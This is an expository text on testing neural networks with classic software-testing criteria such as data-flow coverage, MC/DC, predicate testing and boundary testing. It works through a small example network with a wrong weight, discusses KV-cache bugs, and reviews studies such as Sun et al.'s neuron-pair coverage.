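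Ordinary programs rarely come near this worst case. *An empirical evaluation (and specification) of the all-du-paths testing criterion* examined an industrial system in which 80% of the subroutines needed ten or fewer tests. Only one of the 143 subroutines needed an intractable number, and that one was tractable under all-uses. A layer of ReLU neurons written as if-else statements is the worst case because it places many decisions between a value's definition and its use, and none of them affects that value.

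### Measuring how much a value contributes

A more informative analysis would weigh each use instead of just recording it. *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) adapts program slicing, a debugging technique that finds the statements affecting a chosen result. The adaptation is difficult because nearly every neuron in a network affects every output to some degree, whereas a statement in an ordinary program either affects the result or does not.

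Their tool, NNSlicer, first records each neuron's average output over the training data. For a particular input, it measures how far each neuron departs from its average, then works backwards from the chosen output. If neuron *i* feeds neuron *n* through weight *w*ᵢ, its local contribution is

contribution of *n* × Δ*y*ₙ × *w*ᵢ × Δ*y*ᵢ

where Δ*y* is a neuron's departure from its average. The tool discards the smallest contributions and keeps only the signs of the rest.

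The example network wrongly rejects (0.6, 0.2), where *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is 0.4. If inputs are spread evenly over the square, both neurons average 1/6. The low *h*₁ lowers the score by about 0.167 relative to its average, and the high *h*₂ raises it by 0.6 × 0.233 = 0.14. The formula therefore gives *h*₁ a positive contribution to the below-average score and *h*₂ a negative one. This describes how the network computed 0.24, but it takes *h*₂'s weight of 0.6 as given, so it cannot show that the weight should be 1.

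Zhang, Li and colleagues used slices to shrink networks, choose which parts to protect from theft, and detect adversarial examples, but they did not propose a coverage criterion. Across 17 kinds of attack on a small image classifier, their detector caught 100% of adversarial examples on average, with a precision of 0.83, so about one alarm in six was false. Analysing one image took about 40 seconds on that network and over nine minutes on a larger one with 11 million parameters.

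Published coverage criteria based on def-use pairs are hard to find. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers published between 2017 and April 2025 and lists dozens of criteria, none of which pairs definitions with uses. *NPC* (2022) calls one of its criteria data-flow based, but that criterion measures the output values of selected neurons.

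The closest match in the survey is contribution coverage, from a 2021 method called DeepCon. It multiplies a neuron's output by the weight on its connection to the next layer, and counts the connection as covered if the product exceeds a threshold. This fixes the black image problem, since a zero pixel contributes nothing, but it does not reveal the fault in the example network. With a threshold of 0.2, the input (0.9, 0.5) covers both connections into the score, with contributions of 0.4 and 0.24, yet the network gives the right answer.

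### State that changes from one step to the next

Recurrent networks are a partial exception to the write-once pattern. They process a sequence one item at a time and keep a running state, which each step overwrites. A network with a single state value might use this code, where *u* and *w* are learned weights:

```
state = 0
for each item in the sequence:
    state = max(0, u * item + w * state)
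return state
```

The state has four def-use pairs. The initial zero can reach the update or, if the sequence is empty, the return statement. An updated state can reach the next update or the return statement. A one-item sequence takes both exits from the loop header and so achieves full branch coverage, but it exercises only two of the pairs. All-uses coverage also requires an empty sequence and one with at least two items.

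The longer sequence is worth adding because *w* multiplies zero on the first step and has no effect there. Suppose *u* is 1 and *w* should be 0.5, but training produced 0.3. Every one-item sequence still gives the right result, while the sequence 1, 1 gives 1.3 instead of 1.5. Exercising the pair does not always reveal the fault, though. The sequence −1, 1 also carries the state from one update to the next, but that state is zero, so the wrong weight again has no effect.

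A two-item input is also enough to satisfy all-uses for a network that has to remember the first item of a thousand. The network must retain that information through 999 further updates, but all-uses counts them as repeats of the same definition-use pair. Some criteria designed for recurrent networks examine the steps more closely. Guo and colleagues describe one, from a tool called TESTRNN, that checks whether parts of the state change by more than a threshold between adjacent steps.

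Most language models use attention, which keeps old values instead of overwriting them. For each token, every attention layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in a KV cache so that later steps do not have to recompute them. A text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs of an earlier and a later token in each layer. If the layer reads the whole preceding text, any text of that length exercises every pair.

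Some newer models combine attention with recurrent layers. *Marconi* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how this complicates reusing earlier work when two requests begin with the same text. A server can cut an attention cache down to the shared opening because each token has its own entry. It cannot cut back a recurrent state, because later tokens have overwritten the earlier values. To reuse the whole opening, the server needs a copy of the state saved exactly where the opening ends. Saving that copy and resuming from it form another definition-use pair for the tester to cover.

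### Old-fashioned faults in cache memory

Although a model writes each cache entry once, the server reuses the same memory for many requests. This reuse brings back all three faults that data-flow testing was designed to catch. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 29 past cache bugs from vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. In one, a request wrote the entry for its next word into a block of memory that it shared with another request. Both requests, and any later ones that reused the block, then read the wrong word's data. In another, the server needed to load two blocks from ordinary memory but loaded only one and marked both as ready, so the model read whatever the other block contained. Nine of the 29 bugs involved reading an entry that nothing had written since the server last assigned the block.

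Neither case necessarily causes a crash, and standard memory checkers miss these errors because the addresses are valid. KVGuard keeps one bit for each cache entry. It sets the bit when the program writes the entry, clears it when the program gives the entry's block to a new request, and checks it before every read. It also tracks which requests may read or write each block. The tool covered all 29 known bugs and found eight new ones, without false alarms. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it slowed token generation by 3.0% in one system and 7.4% in the other, but it more than tripled the time per token on a very small model under heavy load.

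A checker like this can catch a bad read only if some test triggers it, and def-use pairs can help testers choose those tests. A cache entry may come from processing the prompt, generating a token, ordinary memory or another machine, and a tester can make sure the model reads entries from each source. Many of the bugs Cheong and colleagues list arose only when the server combined several such features.

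Timing can defeat even this approach. In *Shared KV Caching for Replicated 27B Inference*, Li (2026) ran two copies of a model that shared a cache. When asked to retrieve a number from a long text, one copy correctly answered 938639. The other reused the shared cache and answered 938624, with no error message. Li traced the wrong answer to a copying routine that did not wait for the preceding graphics processor operation to finish, so it could copy old bytes.

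In controlled trials, the routine failed all 120 checks when Li delayed the preceding operation and passed all 120 without the delay. Both sets of trials exercised the same write and read, so a coverage tool would have reported the pair as covered after the first successful trial, even though the fault remained. All 720 checks passed in trials that enforced the right order by one of three methods.

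Cache tests do have a convenient oracle, which is the output computed without the cache. When Li made the second copy recompute the whole text this way, the correct number returned. Such comparisons matter because crashes reveal only some faults. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines (2025)* found that more than 35% of the bugs in five inference engines had other symptoms. But the comparison can only check the inference code. If the model has a bad weight, it will use that weight both with and without the cache, and the two wrong answers will match.

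## Testing the predicates inside a neural network

The path and data-flow tests both missed the wrong weight in the example network. Predicate testing looks more closely at the true-or-false expressions, or predicates, that pick each branch. According to a University of Maryland lecture on the method, a wrong outcome can come from a mistake in the predicate itself or in the statements that ran before it. The predicates in a trained network are simple and written by a programmer, so mistakes are more likely in the learned numbers that feed them.

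### Three conditions, four tests

Aviation rules require modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical software. Chilenski and Miller (1994) say in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* that it meets a need for extensive testing of complex true-or-false expressions in safety-critical programs. *Annotating Control-Flow Graphs for Formalized Test Coverage Criteria* (2024) lists its requirements: the tests must reach every entry and exit of the program, produce every outcome of every decision and every condition, and show that each condition independently affects its decision. To show this for one condition, the tester needs two tests with different outcomes for that condition and for the decision, but the same outcomes for every other condition.

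Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, use this decision as an example:

((*a* > 3) or (*b* = 0)) and (*c* ≠ 4)

| Test | *a* > 3 | *b* = 0 | *c* ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 already give every condition and the decision both values. But all three conditions change between them, so they do not show which one changed the decision. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in *a* > 3, tests 3 and 4 only in *b* = 0, and tests 1 and 4 only in *c* ≠ 4. The decision changes in each of these pairs, so the four tests satisfy MC/DC.

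Testing every combination of three conditions would take eight tests. The saving grows quickly, because a decision with *n* conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, but *n* + 1 tests are often enough to satisfy MC/DC. For 20 conditions that is 21 tests instead of more than a million. Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many aviation developers consider the requirement difficult and exorbitantly expensive.

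### Mistakes inside a comparison

MC/DC depends only on whether each condition is true or false. A tester can make *a* > 3 false with *a* = 1 and true with *a* = 10, and both tests would still pass if the programmer had written *a* ≥ 3 or *a* > 5.

Kuo-Chung Tai designed three criteria around the mistakes that programmers make in predicates. *Predicate-based test generation for computer programs* (Tai, 1993) introduced Boolean-operator testing (BOR) and Boolean and relational operator testing (BRO). *Theory of fault-based predicate testing for computer programs* (Tai, 1996) added Boolean and relational expression testing (BRE).

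| Criterion | Mistakes it targets | Values to try in each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| BOR | "and" in place of "or", a missing or extra "not" | true and false |
| BRO | the same, plus a wrong relational operator, such as ≥ in place of > | left side less than, equal to and greater than the right |
| BRE | the same, plus some arithmetic mistakes, such as *a* > 4 in place of *a* > 3 | left side smaller by a small amount ε, equal, and larger by ε |

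Trying every combination of these values would again take too many tests. Tai proved that a predicate with *n* "and" or "or" operators needs at most *n* + 2 tests for BOR and 2*n* + 3 for BRO or BRE. Wong (2012), in *Requirements-based Test Generation for Predicate Testing*, explains how to construct them, starting with the single comparisons and combining their tests one operator at a time. For the decision above, this procedure can produce the same four BOR tests as MC/DC. For BRO it produces five:

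| *a* | *b* | *c* | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 3 | true |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | true |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | false |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | false |
| 4 | −1 | 4 | false |

The top row would expose *a* > 4 written by mistake, because it would make the decision false. The middle row would expose *a* ≥ 3, because it would make the decision true. Every value in the table is within 1 of its threshold, so if the variables are whole numbers, the same five tests also satisfy BRE with ε = 1.

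If *a* can take fractional values, the tester has to choose ε. Tests at 3 − ε, 3 and 3 + ε can miss a threshold that is too high by less than ε, so a smaller ε lets the tester catch smaller mistakes.

### One comparison per neuron

A ReLU neuron written as an if-else has one condition and no "and" or "or", so MC/DC reduces to branch coverage. The inputs (0.9, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.5), which covered every branch of the example network and revealed nothing, also satisfy MC/DC.

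Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, concluded that MC/DC is either trivial or intractable for neural networks. If the neurons use the arctangent, a smooth function without an if-else, one test is enough. If they use ReLU, Cheng and colleagues argue, the number of possible branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. But path coverage counts those combinations, while MC/DC applies to each decision separately. So *n* ReLU neurons have only 2*n* outcomes to cover, and each input covers *n* of them.

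Tai's criteria add little at the level of a neuron. A neuron's predicate has no Boolean operators, so BOR has nothing to check. BRO adds a test in which the total is exactly zero, to distinguish > from ≥. But Huybrechs (2025), in *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*, points out that both branches of a ReLU neuron give 0 at that point, so the output is the same with either operator.

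BRE seems better suited to networks because a wrong weight is an arithmetic mistake, but its tests may still miss one. They must bring each neuron's total just above zero, to zero and just below it. The tester rarely knows the right total and can only judge the final answer, which a neuron hardly affects when its total, and therefore its output, is near zero. In the example network, the wrong weight multiplies *h*₂, so tests on the border where *h*₂ switches on are the least likely to reveal it. Boundary tests are more useful at the final decision because its two branches lead to different answers.

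### Choosing among ten classes

Many networks end in a more complicated decision than approve or reject. A network that reads handwritten digits computes ten scores, *s*₀ to *s*₉, and answers with the digit that has the highest one. It answers 3 if

*s*₃ > *s*₀ and *s*₃ > *s*₁ and *s*₃ > *s*₂ and *s*₃ > *s*₄ and … and *s*₃ > *s*₉

This is a compound decision with nine conditions joined by "and". MC/DC requires one test in which all nine are true and, for each condition, one test in which only that condition is false. If only *s*₃ > *s*₇ is false, then, ignoring ties, 7 has the highest score and 3 the second highest, because 3 still scores higher than the other eight digits.

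The digit 3 therefore needs nine tests in which it comes second, one behind each of the other digits. The same applies to every digit, so MC/DC over all ten classes requires 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of winner and runner-up. Each input gives only one pair, so the suite needs at least 90 inputs. The same inputs cover the tests in which all nine conditions are true, because each digit wins in nine of the 90 pairs. With *K* classes there are *K*(*K* − 1) pairs, or 999,000 for 1,000 kinds of object.

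A coverage tool would not report these tests as missing. Programmers usually find the highest score with a loop containing one if-statement, which compares each score with the best so far. A single image can exercise both branches. If the program instead calls a library function that returns the position of the highest score, the tool may find no branches at all. The 90 pairs appear only when the tester writes the decision out in full.

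The pairs are still a useful list because a person can understand what each one means. The tester can see whether the suite contains a 4 that the network nearly read as a 9, and a 9 that it nearly read as a 4. Counting the pairs requires no extra labelling if the images already have labels. Some pairs may be very rare or impossible for a particular network, and as with infeasible paths, the tester may be unable to tell which. The count also ignores the size of the lead, so an image that scores 50 for 4 and 2 for 9 covers the pair as well as one that scores 50 and 49.

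### Neurons as conditions for other neurons

Sun and colleagues also looked for compound decisions in the hidden layers, treating each neuron as a decision whose conditions are the neurons in the layer before it. In ordinary MC/DC, a condition changes only by switching between true and false. A neuron can switch on or off, which they call a sign change, or stay on or off while its total changes substantially, which they call a value change. They define four criteria, one for each combination of a sign or value change in the condition with a sign or value change in the decision.

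They illustrate them with a small network with two inputs, *p* and *q*, and two hidden layers of three neurons. Before ReLU, the totals in the first hidden layer are

*n*₁ = 4*p* + *q*

*n*₂ = −2*q*

*n*₃ = *q* − *p*

The next layer uses the outputs of these neurons, so any negative total counts as zero:

*m*₁ = 2*n*₁ − 7*n*₂ + *n*₃

*m*₂ = 3*n*₁ + 6*n*₂ − 5*n*₃

*m*₃ = −*n*₁ + 4*n*₂ + 9*n*₃

Each criterion compares two inputs. Sun and colleagues count a neuron as on when its total is zero or more.

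| Criterion | Earlier layer | Later neuron | Example, as (*p*, *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | only the chosen neuron switches | switches | (0.1, 0) and (0, −1): *n*₁ switches off, *m*₁ goes from 0.8 to −14 |
| Value-sign | no neuron switches, but the chosen one changes substantially | switches | (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1): *m*₃ goes from 8 to −0.5 |
| Sign-value | only the chosen neuron switches | does not switch, but changes substantially | (0, −1) and (0.1, −0.1): *n*₁ switches on, *m*₂ goes from 12 to 2.1 |
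| Value-value | no neuron switches, but the chosen one changes substantially | does not switch, but changes substantially | (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5): *m*₃ goes from 8 to 2.7 |

The coverage score is the share of neuron pairs in adjacent layers for which the suite contains two suitable inputs.

Sign-sign coverage is the closest to MC/DC, but it does not isolate the effect of one neuron. In the example, *n*₁ falls from 0.4 to 0. This lowers *m*₁ by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, bringing it to 0, which still counts as on. The change in *n*₂ switches *m*₁ off, because *n*₂ rises from 0 to 2 and lowers *m*₁ by another 14. Since *n*₂ counts as on in both cases, the pair satisfies the criterion as if *n*₁ had switched *m*₁ off. Unlike a condition that stays true in an ordinary decision, a neuron that stays on can change by any amount and so affect the outcome.

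Neurons also lack the clear meaning of a condition such as *age < 12* in the fare function. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) argues that developers cannot enforce the meaning of a single neuron and can only study it after training. It concludes that criteria based on a network's internal structure are less likely to help directly.

The number of pairs is also a practical problem, because it grows with the product of the sizes of adjacent layers. A network with hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons has 67 × 22 + 22 × 63 = 2,860 pairs between hidden layers. Sun and colleagues tried keeping only the ten strongest connections into each neuron, which gave similar coverage. For large image networks, *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) replaces single neurons with feature maps, which are groups of neurons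 that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. This leaves fewer pairs to test, but each pair covers many neurons.

### What the searches found

Sun and colleagues trained ten networks with three to five hidden layers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each network classified at least 97% of the validation images correctly. To cover a pair of neurons, the program started from an existing image and searched for a second image that produced the required changes. For a fixed activation pattern, the requirements are linear inequalities, so a standard solver can find the image that meets them with the smallest maximum change to any pixel. In three of the networks, the average search took less than a second.

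The table gives the lowest and highest results among the ten networks.

| Criterion | Coverage | Test pairs with an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% |
| Value-sign | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% |
| Sign-value | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% |
| Value-value | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% |

The searches found errors in networks that did well on ordinary images, but it is less clear how much the criteria contributed. The solver looks for small changes to an image, which is also the standard way to find adversarial examples. Sun and colleagues did not report how often equally small changes would have altered the network's answer if the solver had ignored the neuron pairs.

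Coverage alone is also a weak indicator of how many errors a network makes. Four of the networks reached at least 99.7% sign-sign coverage, but their shares of adversarial examples were 8.4%, 9.4%, 12.0% and 18.9%. Sun and colleagues recommend reading the two figures together and consider a network robust if it has high coverage and few adversarial examples.

They tried this on two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, one with 14,208 hidden neurons and the other with 1,536. Sign-sign coverage was at least 99.7% for both. Adversarial examples made up about 1.5% of the tests for the larger network and about 7% for the smaller one. A standard attack called FGSM, which changes the pixels in the direction most likely to cause an error, also fooled the smaller network more easily. So the comparison worked, but it relied on the share of adversarial examples, and FGSM gave the same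 ranking without any coverage measure.

The solver is too slow for larger networks, so Sun and colleagues used a heuristic search that begins with FGSM, an adversarial attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, sign-sign coverage exceeded 90% and an average of 84.36% of the generated tests were adversarial. Starting the search with an attack probably explains much of that adversarial share. On VGG16, a large network for recognising objects, the same search covered pairs in which the condition was an arbitrary group of neurons. Between 10.5% and 14.6% of those tests were adversarial, and the share was higher for larger groups.

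Sun and colleagues also measured sign-sign coverage on ordinary validation images instead of generated ones, starting with images of 0 alone, then 0 and 1, and so on up to all ten digits. Coverage rose steadily with the number of digits, although it stayed around 30% or lower. They took the rise as evidence that the measure reflects how varied a test suite is. But each step also added about a thousand images, which created more pairs to compare. Coverage could therefore have risen even if every new image had shown another 0.

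### Choices that change the score

The value criteria require a substantial change, which Sun and colleagues let the developer define through a value function. In the digit experiments, the later neuron's total had to at least double for sign-value coverage and grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage. They acknowledge that these choices are empirical. Under the fivefold threshold, a rise from 0.001 to 0.005 is substantial but a rise from 10 to 40 is not. The drop from 8 to 2.7 in their own illustration of value-value coverage would not have counted in the experiments either, because it is a factor of only 2.96.

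The value function for the earlier neuron was left unspecified to save time. If any change in that neuron's value counts, two inputs that switch a later neuron without switching anything in the layer before it can cover the later neuron's pairs with every neuron in that layer at once. This may partly explain why value-sign coverage reached 100% in nine of the ten networks. It also means the score is weak evidence of whether any particular earlier neuron has an effect.

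The number of errors also depends on a distance limit. Sun and colleagues use local robustness around labelled images as their oracle and measure distance as the largest change to any pixel. They say the right limit depends on the problem. Their chart of adversarial examples for three networks that classify digits extends to changes of 0.3 per pixel, nearly a third of the way from black to white. A stricter limit would reduce the number of errors counted, while a looser one might include images that no longer show the same digit.

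This oracle checks only whether the answers agree. If a network classifies a particular 7 as a 1 and also classifies every slightly altered copy as a 1, all those tests pass. A network could misclassify every 7 with a bar through its stem and still have no adversarial examples among them.

### Testing on the border

In the example network, three inputs satisfy the idea behind sign-sign coverage, with the final approval as the decision:

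| Input (*x*, *y*) | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Learned score | Answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject | reject |
| (0.6, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | approve | approve |
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.42 | approve | approve |

Switching on either *h*₁ or *h*₂ changes the answer while the other stays at 0, so these tests isolate each neuron properly, unlike the tests of *n*₁ and *m*₁. All three answers are right despite the wrong weight. The tests show that *h*₂ can affect the decision, but not that it does so by the right amount.

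The wrong weight gives a wrong score for every input with *x* greater than *y*, which is half of the square. The network gives the wrong answer on only 7.5% of the square, so 85% of the inputs with a wrong score still get the right answer. The wrong answers lie between the border where the network switches from rejecting to approving and the border where it should switch.

For the final comparison, BRE requires inputs whose score is at or very close to the threshold of 0.3. One such input is (0.75, 0.25), where *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is 0.5. The learned score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which does not exceed the threshold, so the network rejects the input. The correct score is 0.5, so the network should approve it.

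The position along the border matters. Where *h*₂ is off, the learned border coincides with the right one. The input (0.6, 0.7), for example, scores 0.3 with either weight, and both networks reject it. The learned border has three straight pieces, one for each activation pattern that it crosses:

| Neurons on | Learned border | From | To | Length | Exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₂ | *x* − *y* = 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.35 | yes |
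| *h*₁ and *h*₂ | 4*x* + *y* = 3.25 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.65, 0.65) | 0.41 | yes, except at (0.65, 0.65) |
| *h*₁ | *x* + *y* = 1.3 | (0.65, 0.65) | (0.3, 1) | 0.49 | no |

A test at a random point on this border has about a 61% chance of exposing the fault, compared with 7.5% for a random input. One test in the middle of each piece would certainly expose it. Path coverage is useful here for deciding where to place the boundary tests, though a large network has far too many pieces to test them all.

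A tester can also approach the border without knowing the weights, by repeatedly halving the distance between a rejected input and an approved one. The midpoint of (0.1, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.1) is (0.45, 0.3), which the network rightly rejects. The midpoint of that input and (0.8, 0.1) is (0.625, 0.2), which the network rejects with a score of 0.255. The correct score is 0.425, so the second new test reveals the fault. Starting from (0.1, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.9) would never reveal it, because *h*₂ is off at every point between them.

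Each step of this search requires the right answer for a new input. Here, the formula with a weight of 1 gives that answer, but images have no such formula. The halfway point is also a problem for images, because averaging the pixels of a car and a truck produces a double exposure that resembles neither.

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) introduces Mimicry, a tool that blends images in a different way. It uses a generator, a second neural network trained to produce images like those the classifier learned from. The generator represents each image as layers of numbers, with some layers mainly controlling shape and others texture or colour. Mimicry generates an image of one class and takes the classifier's runner-up as the target class. It then mixes the image's numbers with those of an image from the target class, adjusting the proportions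 layer by layer until the classifier gives the two classes nearly equal probabilities. Covering the 90 pairs of winner and runner-up does not require the two probabilities to be close.

Weissl and colleagues tested Mimicry on five collections of images, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet, a large set of photographs. Mimicry consistently found inputs closer to the border than two earlier tools did, and human assessors judged more of its images to be valid. This second advantage mattered most for the more complex collections, where the earlier tools produced mainly corrupted or invalid images.

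Boundary testing of an image classifier therefore needs a good generator and people to label the images it produces. Images near the boundary are the hardest to label, because one halfway between a 5 and a 6 may have no right label. If people cannot agree on the digit, the classifier's uncertainty is reasonable and the test reveals no fault. If they all see a 5 but the classifier scores 5 and 6 equally, its boundary is in the wrong place.

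## Deciding what a passed test shows about a network

A passed test shows that a program gave the right answer for one input. Testers of ordinary software infer more from it because they assume that inputs that follow the same path all pass or all fail, that the program is already nearly correct, that every branch implements some requirement, and that most of the code will stay the same after the next change. A tester cannot safely make any of these assumptions about a neural network.

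### Inputs on the same path

Rapps and Weyuker set a condition for perfect path testing that either all the inputs covering the same part of a program cause an error or none of them does. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) call this condition homogeneity in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*.

Homogeneity reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose a tester wants to be 95% confident that a program fails on fewer than 1% of the inputs on some path. If the path is homogeneous, one passed test is enough. Otherwise the tester needs 299 random inputs from that path, all passing, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

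A ReLU network applies the same linear formula to all inputs with the same activation pattern. Whether those inputs are homogeneous (all answered correctly or all answered incorrectly) also depends on the correct answers, which come from outside the network. The example network gets some inputs right and others wrong on two of its seven feasible paths.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued that the problem is much more widespread in practice. Coverage criteria for networks divide the possible inputs into very small regions, for example by which neurons are on. In the paper's preliminary study, adversarial examples appeared throughout this divided space, while natural samples were very sparse. A correctly classified photograph is therefore weak evidence about the rest of its region, which may also contain altered copies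 that the network gets wrong.

They also concluded that the search for adversarial examples, rather than high coverage, was probably why earlier studies had found errors. The same could be true of the experiments by Sun and colleagues.

*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) reports a further argument that the criteria may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for natural inputs that the network misclassifies. A region is too coarse if it contains both a correctly read 7 and an adversarial copy of it, because testing one does not show how the network handles the other. Natural errors are rare, and the criteria spread them over so many regions that few are likely to share one.

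He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, measured how thinly natural images are spread across activation regions. They recorded the activation pattern of each image in MNIST and CIFAR-10. If *n* images fall into *m* regions, their redundancy ratio is (*n* − *m*)/*n*, which is zero when every image has its own region. The ratio was almost zero for all the standard image networks they tried, so a tester who wanted 299 natural images from one region would usually find only one.

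The ratio exceeded 0.8 when small networks trained on digits received random data. So inputs to these networks often share a region, but mainly in parts of the input space that contain no real digits.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, accept that adversarial inputs violate the homogeneity assumption and add that a more varied test suite does not necessarily have higher coverage. They propose grouping misclassified images by visual features and type of mistake, and counting each group as one fault. This grouping also assumes that similar cases fail for the same reason, but it bases similarity on the images and errors instead of the path.

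### Small slips in a nearly correct program

What a passed test rules out also depends on which faults are plausible. Mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether the tests detect them, relies on the competent programmer hypothesis. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) state it formally in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* as the assumption that a program either computes the intended function or is close to one that does.

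They showed how much this kind of reasoning can reduce the number of tests needed for decision tables, which list combinations of yes-or-no conditions and the actions that follow. A table with *n* conditions and *m* rules has up to 2ⁿ possible inputs. Under certain assumptions, including that no two rules have the same set of actions, at most 2*nm* well-chosen tests can distinguish it from every other table with the same conditions and actions. For 20 conditions and 10 rules, that is 400 tests instead of about a million.

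The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed even for human programmers. In *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021), Stein, Herbold and colleagues cite one early study that classed about 20% of bugs as simple and another that put the figure at about 85%. They tried to recreate 397 real bugs from five Java projects by applying chains of small changes to the corrected code. They concluded that the hypothesis seems true, but that the usual small changes cannot reliably reproduce real bugs, mainly because they do not add method calls or whole blocks of code.

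In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Panichella and Liem (2021) point out that the "programmer" of a trained model is an optimisation procedure, which produces different faults from a human programmer. It will learn from biased data, such as the tickets of clerks who overcharged students, and the resulting fault need not be a small mistake in any one place. It will not duplicate a layer or swap one kind of neuron for another.

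Panichella and Liem also consider "close to the correct version" ill-defined for a learned model. A perfect score on the training data suggests that the model has memorised its examples, and even a perfect score on new examples does not guarantee that it behaves as intended.

Closeness is no easier to define by comparing weights. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect, so the network computes the same function with different weights. A correct network, if one exists, therefore has infinitely many equivalent versions, some with weights very far from those of the trained network.

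### What an unreached neuron means

If the tests for the fare function never reach block D, the tester checks the specification for the requirement that the block implements. If the specification includes a zone surcharge that nobody tested, the suite needs another test. If it does not mention the surcharge, someone has to add the requirement or remove the code. The block may also be unreachable, for instance because the operator has abolished zone 3, in which case the programmer can delete it as dead code.

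Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, ask what an uncovered neuron means and what a tester should do about it. A neuron that computes max(0, 12 − age) would be easy to interpret, because it stays off only if the suite contains no children under 12, but most neurons have no such obvious meaning.

Some neurons can never switch on. If every input is between 0 and 1, the total of a first-layer neuron is at most its bias plus the sum of its positive weights. A neuron with weights of 0.4 and −0.9 and a bias of −0.5 can reach only −0.1, so a developer can delete it without changing any answer. Other neurons can switch on in theory, but only for arrangements of pixels that no camera would produce, so leaving them inactive is not a gap in the test suite.

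Inactive neurons may also be common. He and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a large proportion of ReLU neurons in a trained network stay either on or off for the whole training set. *NCCR* (2025) reports that images of the same class activate very similar neurons, and argues that blindly increasing neuron coverage is therefore unreasonable. If a suite has many images from every class, the neurons it has not activated may respond only to images unlike any in the suite.

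An inactive neuron can also contribute to a right answer. Code that does not run has no effect on the result, but the next layer uses a neuron's zero like any other value. For the input (0.6, 0.9), the example network's score is exactly right because *h*₂ is off, which keeps the wrong weight from affecting it.

Researchers may be able to describe what more neurons do. Since a concept need not correspond to a single neuron, many have used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activity in units meant to be easier to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model's original neurons can be as sparse a set of features as those units. A tester who knew what an uncovered neuron responded to could look for an input that activates it. The description would show what the network had learned, but the tester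 would still need to know whether anyone had required it.

High coverage can also hide a missing requirement. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) warns that a test set with high neuron coverage may share the biases of the training set. If a pedestrian detector never saw a wheelchair user in training, it may have no neuron that responds to wheelchairs, and a test suite without wheelchair users could still reach 100% neuron coverage. Ordinary code can omit a requirement too, but a tester can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and notice when that code is missing.

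### Coverage after retraining

When a programmer changes the zone surcharge from 2 to 3, the other blocks of the fare function stay the same. The tester needs to rerun the tests that reach block D but can keep all their coverage results.

Training changes a network less selectively. The example network has eight learned numbers: two weights and a bias for each neuron, and two weights in the score. It scores the input (0.6, 0.2) as 0.24 instead of 0.4. Suppose a developer tries to correct this with one training step. The error is the squared difference between the two scores, and the step moves each number by 0.1 times the slope of that error.

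| Learned number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *h*₂'s weight on *x* | 1 | 1.012 |
| *h*₂'s weight on *y* | −1 | −0.996 |
| *h*₂'s bias | 0 | 0.019 |
| *v*, the weight of *h*₂ in the score | 0.6 | 0.613 |

The score rises to about 0.262. A programmer who knew the fault would have changed only *v*, but the training step also moves the line where *h*₂ switches on. The input (0.5, 0.51) used to leave *h*₂ off and now turns it on, so its old coverage record is wrong. The other four numbers stay the same because *h*₁ is off for (0.6, 0.2). A step on (0.9, 0.5), which turns both neurons on, would change all eight numbers.

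A network retrained from scratch is hard to compare with the original, because a neuron in one need not correspond to the neuron in the same position in the other. Panichella and Liem note that repeating the same training on the same data can produce major differences, because the process is partly random. They compare the usual way of revising a model to having independent teams rewrite a program many times.

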